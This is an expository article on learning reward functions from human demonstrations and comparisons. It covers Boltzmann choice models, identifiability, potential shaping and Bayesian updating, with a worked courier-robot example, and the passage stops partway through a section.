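# Learning Rewards from Demonstrations and Comparisons Together, and Whether One Reward Can Be Identified for Several People

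## Rewards, demonstrations, comparisons and identifiability

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from that person's behaviour or answers. It exists because engineers often find it hard to write the objective as a formula. Few engineers could write code that specifies how a delivery robot should weigh a late parcel against a startled pedestrian, but almost anyone can steer the robot down a street acceptably, or watch two runs and say which was better. Steering the robot produces a demonstration, and picking the better run produces a comparison. Roboticists use both, as do developers of language models, who typically train a model first on answers that people wrote and then on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

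### Terms

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the robot or program can do in it. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, action or response, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one delivery from door to door, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, while *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) adds rewards without discounting over a fixed number of steps. The undiscounted sum is enough for a short delivery. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function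 and searches for a policy with a high expected return, while *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations.

A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person produces to show what they want. With a robot arm, the person might guide the arm by hand, steer it remotely or act in virtual reality. A *comparison* is a person's answer when asked which of two trajectories they prefer. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a comparison carries at most one bit of information, much less than a demonstration. But steering a robot with many joints through a demonstration is awkward, and people do not always act as they would like a machine to act. Earlier research on driving suggests that they want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

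*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) applies the same terms to language models by treating the prompt as the state and the response as the action. It takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check for recent changes. The person prefers the second answer, presumably because it is right, but a single comparison can't show whether the added caution also mattered.

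### A courier robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels along city pavements, and two features summarise each run: its speed $s$ and its clearance $c$, the distance it keeps from pedestrians. Measure both relative to an ordinary run, so that an ordinary run has $s = 0$ and $c = 0$. The return of a run $\xi$ is linear in the features:

$$R(\xi) = w_s\, s(\xi) + w_c\, c(\xi).$$

The weights $w_s$ and $w_c$ measure how much the person cares about each feature, and learning the reward means learning the weights. Someone with $w_s = 1$ and $w_c = 2$ would give up two units of speed for one unit of clearance.

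Linear rewards like this are standard in the robotics literature, and the courier is only a little simpler than systems that researchers build. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, with a true reward that weights progress towards the goal at 0.30, clearance at 0.10, smoothness of the path at 0.05, collisions at −0.25 and the distance pedestrians have to deviate at −0.20. Linearity restricts what a reward can express. For example, the courier's reward cannot represent the view that clearance stops mattering beyond two metres unless a designer supplies a feature for it.

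An even smaller version is enough for most arithmetic. In it, all runs keep the same clearance and differ only in pace $x$, which is −1 (slow), 0 (normal) or +1 (fast). The return is $wx$, where $w$ is a single weight. A customer waiting for lunch might have $w = 1$, and one who has ordered a wedding cake might have $w = -1$.

### From returns to choices

To infer a reward from choices, one needs an assumption about how the reward produces the choices. The simplest is that people always take the option with the highest return. It breaks at the first slip, since one careless answer can contradict every reward under consideration. The usual replacement is the *Boltzmann choice model*. Faced with a menu $C$ of options, a person picks option $i$ with probability

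$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(i))}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(\beta R(j))}.$$

The number $\beta \ge 0$ is the *rationality coefficient*. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. For the courier with $w = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, a person choosing among all three paces picks fast with probability 0.67, normal with 0.24 and slow with 0.09. Raising $\beta$ to 3 increases the probability of fast to 0.95.

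With two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers A and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Only the difference in return enters.

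One derivation of the exponentials supposes that the person perceives each option's return with a random error and picks the option that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the logistic formula follows exactly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents the model this way. The formula is also practical, because with a linear reward, fitting comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features, which standard statistics packages can do.

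The model is a crude account of human psychology. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the coefficient $\beta$ is commonly fixed at 1, which treats all answers as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that people's errors are often systematic rather than random. For example, when told about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The paper keeps the formula but lowers $\beta$ for answers that a language model flags as probably biased. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues, more fundamentally, that no utility function captures the reasons people act on, even if their choices are modelled as noisy.

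Tung and colleagues simulated what happens when a learner assumes the wrong choice model. When the simulated users overweighted rare collisions, as people tend to, a learner that assumed plain expected return made worse decisions than one that modelled the overweighting, even as the number of comparisons grew. When the users did judge by expected return, the simpler learner did better. No human subjects took part, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a learner with the wrong choice model can account for a person's fear of rare accidents only by changing the reward it infers.

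Given a choice model, the standard way to fit the reward is *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, one searches for the weights that maximize the sum of the logarithms of the choice probabilities.

If a customer prefers a fast run to a normal one in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimate with $\beta = 1$ is $w = \log(73/27)$, or about 0.99.

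### One formula, two menus

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that demonstrations and comparisons are both choices from a menu, and that they differ mainly in what the menu contains. In a comparison, the person sees an explicit menu of two trajectories and picks one. In a demonstration, the menu is implicit and consists of every feasible trajectory the person could have produced. The same Boltzmann formula applies to both, but the sum in the denominator is longer for a demonstration.

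The idea also applies beyond demonstrations and comparisons. For example, a person who can switch a robot off chooses between doing so and doing nothing. To score these options, Jeon and colleagues use a grounding function, which translates each option into a trajectory. If the person switches the robot off, it freezes where it stands, and if they do nothing, it carries on. In demonstrations and comparisons, the options are already trajectories, so the grounding function leaves them unchanged.

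For the courier with $\beta = 1$, the menus give these probabilities of choosing the fast run:

| What the person does | Menu | $w = 1$ | $w = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a run | slow, normal, fast | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Compares fast with normal | normal, fast | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Compares fast with slow | slow, fast | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three rows depend on the same $w$, so the two sources can inform one estimate. With $w = 1$, the odds of fast against normal are $e$ to 1, about 2.7 to 1, whether or not slow is also an option. Statisticians call this property Luce's choice axiom. A well-known weakness is that the formula treats near-identical options as separate. Adding a second slow run that differs from the first by a centimetre lowers the probability of demonstrating fast from 0.67 to 0.61, although nothing that matters to anyone has changed. This problem is rare with comparisons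 but hard to avoid with demonstrations, because a real robot has endless near-identical trajectories and somebody has to decide how to count them.

Getting the menu itself wrong is a worse error, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for implicit menus. Suppose the courier's fast gear is locked while a customer with $w = 1$ gives demonstrations. The customer can show only normal or slow runs, and shows normal 73% of the time. If the estimator assumes that all three paces were available, the lack of fast runs leads maximum likelihood to put $w$ at about −0.4, which has the wrong sign because the customer wants speed. Further demonstrations with the gear locked would only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong estimate. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways a robot can assume the wrong menu and finds that some of them, on average, neither help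 nor hurt.

Some researchers also apply the menu step by step. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a demonstration as a series of choices among actions, and scores each action by the return the person can expect after taking it. For a courier that picks its pace once, at the start, the two versions are the same. Over longer tasks with chance events they can differ, because a person choosing step by step controls the actions but not what happens in the street next.

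### What "identifiable" means

More data helps by making the estimate of the courier's weight $w$ more precise, because it gives a more exact measure of how often the customer prefers fast to normal. The standard error is about 0.23 with 100 comparisons of the two and about 0.023 with 10,000.

If the two-feature courier is in a narrow corridor, each extra unit of speed brings it one unit closer to the people it passes. Every feasible run then has $c = -s$, so its return is $(w_s - w_c)\,s$. A person with weights (1, 2) and a person with weights (3, 4) both assign a run the return $-s$, so they give the same demonstrations and the same answers to comparisons, with the same probabilities. Ten million choices would give precise estimates of those probabilities but could not show which person was choosing, because any record of choices is equally likely under both sets of weights.

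A reward is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind, under a stated model of how people choose, fixes it uniquely. The corridor weights are not identifiable because different weights lead to the same distribution of choices, so neither more data nor a different algorithm would help. Kang (2026) makes this point about demonstrations in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, explaining that if two rewards produce the same distribution of data, no estimator can distinguish them from that data.

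Data of a different kind, or from a different place, does help. In an open square, the courier can speed up without crowding anyone, so people can compare a run with $s = 1$ and $c = 0$ to one with $s = 0$ and $c = 0.6$. Weights (1, 2) give returns of 1 and 1.2, so a person with those weights tends to prefer the second run. Weights (3, 4) give 3 and 2.4, so a person with those tends to prefer the first. Larian and colleagues prove more generally, for linear rewards, that if a second environment offers differences in features that no pair of runs in the first could show, then some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second.

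For Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity matters in an application if rewards that fit the data can lead to different results there. The data determine $w_s - w_c$, which is all a courier needs if it never leaves the corridor, but not enough if it will also cross the square. Some ambiguities remain in every application, such as a constant added to every return, which no choice can reveal.

Whether a reward can be identified depends heavily on the assumed model of how people choose. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people whose answers depend on the reward, on how much attention they pay to a particular pair, and on default leanings. If all three are free to vary, any candidate reward can fit the observed comparisons perfectly, given suitable defaults. Neither a larger neural network nor more answers of the same sort can then recover the reward. A Bayesian prior, meaning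 an initial opinion about which rewards are plausible, does not help either, because it would favour one explanation over another without any support from the data. When a paper reports that a reward is identifiable, it is therefore worth checking how much that result depends on its choice model.

### Two questions

Under the menu view, one can combine demonstrations and comparisons by writing down the probability of each choice, multiplying these probabilities, and fitting the reward. Two differences between the sources complicate this. They may need different rationality coefficients, since steering a robot is harder than pointing at the better of two videos, and a demonstration depends on an implicit menu that a comparison does not need. It is therefore an open question how one estimate should draw on both sources, and whether combining them settles anything about a person's reward that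 either source alone leaves open.

The other question is whose preferences $R$ represents when an estimator fits it to choices from people who want different things. Every formula above contains one reward function, as if one person had made all the choices. Actual datasets pool the answers of many people, and the customer waiting for lunch and the customer with the wedding cake want different things from a courier. Jeon and colleagues remark that most systems have several stakeholders and that combining their preferences ethically remains an open problem. The question of whose preferences a single fitted reward represents comes before that problem.

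## What one person's demonstrations and comparisons can determine

Several different rewards can fit the data perfectly, even if the data are unlimited and all come from one person who has one fixed reward and follows the Boltzmann model.

To see how, suppose the courier's runs can have more than one step. It starts at a depot and can take either the main street straight to the customer, or one path into the park and another from there to the customer. Write $x$ for the reward of the main street, $y$ for the path into the park and $z$ for the path out of it. The robot's owner dislikes crowds, so $x = -3$, while $y = z = -1$. The return is −3 for the main street and −2 for the park route, so with $\beta = 1$ the owner demonstrates the park route with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73.

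### Changes to the reward that leave choices the same

Adding a constant to every return does not affect choices, but adding a constant to every step does, unless all the options have the same number of steps. If 5 is added to the reward for each street, the main street returns 2 and the park route 8, and the owner would demonstrate the park route almost every time. In language models, adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every comparison among those responses unchanged. Zeng and colleagues therefore claim that comparisons determine a unique reward only after assuming that the reward of one reference action is known.

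Multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the ranking of runs, so a person who always takes the best option would act as before. But it changes the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann chooser with a fixed $\beta$. For example, doubling the rewards raises the owner's probability of demonstrating the park route from 0.73 to 0.88.

The least obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Attach an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the run ends. Then replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

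$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, equal to 1 for the courier. In effect, the robot collects the potential of each place when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. Along a run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

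because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A run that ends at the customer's door, where the potential is zero, loses exactly $\Phi(s_0)$, and so does every other run from the same start. For example, give the park a potential of 2 and the depot a potential of 0. Then $y$ rises from −1 to 1, $z$ falls from −1 to −3, and the park route still returns −2. The new reward makes walking into the park a treat and walking out of it a misery, but nobody who watched the owner's choice of route could tell.

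### What each kind of data leaves open

A fourth change is possible only when an action's outcome is uncertain. Suppose the courier can also use a drawbridge that is down half the time, but must commit before seeing it. Choosing the bridge earns 4 if it is down and −2 if it is up. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average, so a demonstrator would choose the bridge equally often under either reward. Skalse and colleagues use the term *S′-redistribution* for moving reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected value.

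The table lists the changes to the reward that cannot be detected from each kind of data, given unlimited data from one known environment with a known discount factor. It leaves out steps that the robot can never reach.

| Data | Changes that leave the data the same | Is the best policy always recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the demonstrator goes | Yes |
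| Boltzmann demonstrations | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; in some tasks, any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the ranking of single steps | No |
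| Noiseless comparisons of whole runs | At least positive scaling and the shaping in the row above for whole runs; the full list is unknown | No |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones because how often someone prefers the better run shows how much better it is. A 73% preference means it is better by 1, and an 88% preference means it is better by 2, whereas someone who always prefers the better run reveals only a ranking. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, this works only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. Their result for fragments also allows some odd questions, such as whether the owner would rather see the robot take the main street or do nothing at all. Answers to that question determine the level of the reward as well as differences between rewards.

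The ambiguity usually doesn't matter if the aim is to find the best policy in the same environment. The exception is noiseless comparisons, because a ranking of outcomes is not enough for choosing between gambles. Suppose a towpath is worth 2, and a bridge is equally likely to be down, which is worth 4, or up, which is worth −2. The bridge averages 1, so the towpath is better. If the bridge being down is worth 9 instead, the bridge averages 3.5 and is better. In both cases, the ranking of outcomes is bridge down, then towpath, then bridge up. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to tasks with several objectives, first describing all the rewards that produce the same comparisons and then examining which guarantees still hold despite the ambiguity.

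The ambiguity can cause serious errors in a new environment. If repairs keep the bridge down 90% of the time, crossing is worth 3.4 on average under the owner's true reward, well above the towpath, but crossing is still worth 1 under the redistributed reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward that fitted the old data can give that action any expected value. This result requires that rewards can vary with an action's outcome. Potential shaping is less harmful because it preserves the best policies in every environment as long as the discount factor stays the same.

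### Putting the two kinds of data together

When both kinds of data are available, their likelihoods multiply. In the limit of infinite data, the true reward maximises each likelihood, so another reward can tie with it only by maximising both. The remaining candidates are the rewards that fit both the demonstrations and the comparisons. A second source therefore helps only if it rules out rewards that fit the first.

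Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources rules out rewards that the other allows, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone. They also warn that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a single environment. For example, any change to the reward that would not affect noisy comparisons of whole runs would not affect Boltzmann demonstrations either, so someone with unlimited comparisons of that kind would learn nothing more from demonstrations in the same environment.

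Real comparisons are usually more restricted, though. Researchers often show people short clips of equal length, and this leaves a gap for demonstrations to fill. Suppose the courier's owner compares clips that each show one street, and judges them by the rewards in the clip. Here are three candidate rewards, with the probabilities they imply for $\beta = 1$:

| Candidate $(x, y, z)$ | Demonstrates the park route | Prefers path into park to main street | Prefers path into park to path out |
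|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (−3, −1, −1) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Shaped (−3, 1, −3) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Shifted by −3 per street (−6, −4, −4) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Demonstrations fix only $y + z - x = 1$, which leaves two of the three numbers free. This rules out the shifted reward but not the shaped one. Comparisons fix $y - x = 2$ and $y = z$, which rules out the shaped reward but leaves one number free, so the shifted reward still fits. Together they give $(x + 2) + (x + 2) - x = 1$, so $x = -3$ and $y = z = -1$. Ruling out the shifted reward matters in practice because a courier trained on it would take the crowded main street.

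The owner could also supply the missing equation without a demonstration, by comparing the two complete routes, which differ in length. When data is limited, one source may still help even if it rules out no rewards that the other couldn't eventually rule out, because it narrows the estimate sooner. DemPref, the method of Bıyık and colleagues, uses demonstrations this way to get a rough estimate before collecting comparisons.

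### What if people compare by regret?

The calculation assumed that the owner judges a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge clips this way. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash, while another shows a car that escapes the wall with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

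Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best that was possible. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip $\zeta$ from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret}(\zeta) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from $s$ onwards. When chance plays a part, they use expected values, so that a foolish bet still counts as foolish after it pays off. The probability of preferring a clip is again logistic, this time in the difference in regret.

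Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret identify the reward. Their definition of "identify" is looser than the one used so far and requires only finding some reward with the same set of optimal policies. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the clips that no other clip beats are exactly the optimal ones, and these show the optimal actions in every state. Comparisons made by partial return can fail to identify the reward even in this looser sense when answers are noiseless, when runs can differ in length, or when clips have a single step and the discount factor is unknown. The shifted reward in the table is an example of the second situation. This is consistent with the results of Skalse and colleagues, who allow fragments of unequal length and take the discount factor as given.

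If the courier's owner compares clips by regret, the comparisons reveal different information about the reward. With the true reward, the main street has regret 1 and each park path has regret 0, so the owner prefers the path into the park to the main street 73% of the time instead of 88%. With the shifted reward, the main street becomes the best route and that figure drops to 12%, so the comparisons alone can now distinguish the shifted reward from the true one. But they can no longer distinguish the shaped reward from the true one, because both give every street the same regret. In this town, comparisons by regret determine only $y + z - x$, as demonstrations do, so combining the two still leaves two numbers free. Whether the two sources complement each other therefore depends on how people compare clips.

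The human evidence comes from a task in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the rewards as dollar amounts: 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, −1 or −2 for each cell of road, and small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On preferences held out from fitting, the regret model had an average log loss (lower is better) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing.

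They then learned a reward under each model and computed the best policy for it. With large training sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, and with smaller ones the regret model did so more often. The comparison somewhat favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return produced a policy worse than driving at random. These results are good evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip, at least in one small task whose rewards they have just learned. They are weaker evidence for regret in harder tasks, where people may not recognise the best course of action. The regret model also takes more computation to fit, because each candidate reward has its own best policy, which Knox and colleagues had to approximate.

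### Two demonstrators with the same reward

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to observe behaviour under the same reward in different circumstances. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) first show how much of the reward one demonstrator leaves undetermined. They assume that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to a Boltzmann-like policy. For any such policy and any assignment $v$ of values to states, exactly one reward produces both. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. Kang credits the same result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

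A policy shows how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from immediate reward and how much from later reward. A second demonstrator who discounts the future differently makes it possible to separate these two parts. Suppose two demonstrators both have the owner's reward, but one multiplies the reward of the second street by 0.95 and the other, who is more impatient, multiplies it by 0.25. The log-odds of taking the park route are $y + \gamma z - x$, which is 1.05 for the first and 1.75 for the second. Neither value alone determines $z$, but subtracting the second from the first gives $0.7z = -0.7$, so $z = -1$ and $y - x = 2$.

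The town has too few choices to determine $x$ and $y$ separately. Cao and colleagues prove that in richer problems, two demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to an added constant if their discount rates or the dynamics of their environments differ enough. In a numerical test with ten states and five actions, they tried to recover a randomly generated reward from exact policies. The reward they fitted to the policy for a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but was wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the reward up to a constant, with some numerical error.

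All of this assumes that the two demonstrators share a reward. Suppose the impatient one minds the main street less, with $x = -2$. That person's log-odds become 0.75, and the same subtraction gives $z = 0.43$. This estimate fits both sets of demonstrations perfectly, but it implies that leaving the park is pleasant when both people dislike it. In larger problems, a mismatch can sometimes, but not always, be detected because no single reward fits both policies. The assumption is much safer when the two demonstrators are the same person in two towns, or on two days when different streets are open.

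One person's demonstrations can sometimes be enough if that person has a deadline, because the future counts for less as time runs out. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same throughout and the reward at the end is known, a sufficiently varied set of possible routes again fixes the reward up to a constant. Outside knowledge can also replace a second demonstrator. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result by van der Laan and colleagues that the reward can be identified exactly if some known policy has zero expected reward in every state. This condition supplies the missing equation for each state.

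### Scale of reward and rationality

Cao and colleagues assume that they know how random the demonstrator is. Without that assumption, the reward would be determined only up to scale, because the rationality coefficient $\beta$ and the reward $R$ appear in the Boltzmann model only as the product $\beta R$. For example, a customer who cares moderately about speed and chooses carefully ($w = 1$, $\beta = 3$) picks a fast run over a normal one 95% of the time, and so does a customer who cares a lot and chooses carelessly ($w = 3$, $\beta = 1$). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that separating $\beta$ from $R$ requires a calibration reward, which is the person's reward on a task where the researcher already knows it.

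For one person and one source, the confusion rarely matters, because the best run and the rate at which the person trades speed for clearance are the same either way. Scale matters when the reward has to be weighed against something else, such as another term in a training objective.

It also matters when one estimate draws on two sources. Suppose demonstrations imply $\beta_D w = 0.5$ and comparisons imply $\beta_C w = 2$. The ratio shows that the person is four times as consistent when comparing, but $w$ remains unknown. A learner that sets both coefficients to 1 instead gets two conflicting values of $w$ for the same person, 0.5 and 2, and treats the demonstrations, including any slips of the joystick, as being as reliable as the comparisons.

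Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how a wrong rationality coefficient affects reward learning. They gave simulated people known rewards to pursue, estimated a coefficient for each type of feedback, and then inferred new rewards. Using the estimated coefficients worked about as well as using the true ones and, when people were very noisy, much better than assuming a coefficient of 1. Setting the coefficient too high did more damage than setting it too low, because the learner then treated people's mistakes as strong evidence about the reward. They also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people are noisy, because a near-random demonstrator has many options and mostly picks ones that reveal little. In a study of seven people using deliberately difficult controls, fitting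 the coefficient helped with demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons. The sample is very small, but the result is in the expected direction.

### Rewards and biases

If $\beta$ could be negative, a customer's choices would not determine even the sign of the reward. A customer who wants speed but tends to pick the slower run ($w = 1$, $\beta = -1$) chooses exactly like one who wants slowness and tends to pick the slower run ($w = -1$, $\beta = 1$). The Boltzmann model excludes the first customer by assuming that $\beta$ is not negative, and no amount of data from either customer could justify that assumption.

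Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as the trivial planner that produces the same policy for every reward. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help. The argument also applies to comparisons, because answering a question is behaviour too and may be biased.

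Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help determine what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be: the person wants nothing and just follows the policy; the person's reward is for doing exactly what they do; or the person's reward is for doing anything else, and they always do the worst thing. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true explanation also adds only a few symbols, so a preference for simplicity cannot reliably distinguish what someone wants from its opposite. They also conjecture, based on informal arguments about how intricate human biases are, that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, but the problem of the reversed reward does not depend on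 this conjecture.

Their own reply is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour, and a learner could be given some of them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two such assumptions. One was that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks and can study their biases there. The other was that people are close to optimal, so the learner starts from an optimal planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

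They tested both methods on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some were only noisy. The score was the percentage of the maximum reward that a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward. On average, the method using known rewards scored 89.5% and the one using a near-optimal start scored 86.4%, compared with 79.7% for assuming Boltzmann choices and 67.0% for assuming perfect ones. Without the near-optimal start, the score fell to 2.6%, which is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

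So modest assumptions can let a learner avoid the impossibility result, at least in simulation. But the first method required a lot of prior knowledge about what someone wants, since it used known rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. Both methods also used a neural network to imitate planning, and it did so imprecisely. For a demonstrator with no bias, exact planning reached 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

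Fitting the rationality coefficient is a simpler remedy that works for some biases. Ghosal and colleagues found that it improved the inferred rewards for simulated people who were short-sighted, but not for those who were too optimistic about their luck. In the most extreme cases, almost every reward the researchers tried explained the biased behaviour equally well.

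## One belief about the reward, updated by both kinds of data

With limited data, few rewards fit perfectly and few can be ruled out, so a learner has to track how plausible each one is. Bayesian methods do this with a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible rewards, which they update whenever the person gives a demonstration or answers a question. DemPref, mentioned earlier, is a Bayesian method that *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced for robots. Bıyık and colleagues later added a better way of choosing questions, a stopping rule, and a theorem about which data to collect first.

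DemPref starts with demonstrations because a learner with no information about the reward needs many questions just to find the right region of possible weights. Even a clumsy demonstration usually helps find that region.

### The two updates

DemPref assumes a linear reward like the courier's, written $R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, with weights $w$ and features $\Phi(\xi)$. It limits the length of $w$ to 1 and treats all such weights as equally plausible at first. Once the person has given demonstrations $\xi_1^D, \dots, \xi_L^D$, the belief is

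$$b_0(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{L} \Phi(\xi_j^D)\Big).$$

The robot then asks questions. When the person answers question $Q_i$ by choosing $q_i$, the robot multiplies its belief in each $w$ by the probability that someone with those weights would give that answer, and rescales the total to 1:

$$b_{i+1}(w) \propto P(q_i \mid Q_i, w)\, b_i(w).$$

Since there are infinitely many possible weights, the program works with a random sample of them, drawn in proportion to the belief. Demonstrations have their own rationality coefficient, $\beta_D$, which Bıyık and colleagues set to 0.02 in most experiments. The coefficient for answers was 1, so they trusted demonstrations far less.

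Suppose the courier considers only three pairs of weights on speed and clearance: (1, 0) for a customer who wants only speed, (0, 1) for one who wants only clearance, and (0.7, 0.7) for one who wants both. The customer demonstrates a balanced run with features (2, 2). In a comparison, the customer then prefers a fast run, (3, 0), to a cautious one, (0, 2). Both coefficients are 1.

The demonstrated run returns 2, 2 and 2.8 under the three candidates, so the beliefs are proportional to $e^2$, $e^2$ and $e^{2.8}$, which gives 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53. The three kinds of customer would prefer the fast run with probabilities 0.95, 0.12 and 0.67. Multiplying each belief by the corresponding probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.37, 0.05 and 0.58.

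### What the missing denominator costs

The formula for $b_0$ omits the denominator of the Boltzmann model, since nobody can list every run a person could have demonstrated with a robot arm. But the denominator depends on $w$, so dropping it changes the belief.

Suppose the demonstration menu contains only the three runs above. A customer who wants only speed would usually demonstrate the fast run, and would demonstrate the balanced one with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^3 + 1)$, or 0.26. That probability is 0.47 for a customer who wants only clearance and 0.57 for one who wants both. The balanced demonstration is therefore evidence that the customer doesn't want only speed, which DemPref's shortcut leaves out.

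| Belief | Speed only (1, 0) | Clearance only (0, 1) | Both (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After the demonstration, without the denominator | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| After the demonstration, with it | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| After the answer, without the denominator | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| After the answer, with it | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

In this example the answer nearly repairs the damage. In general, though, the shortcut has two serious faults.

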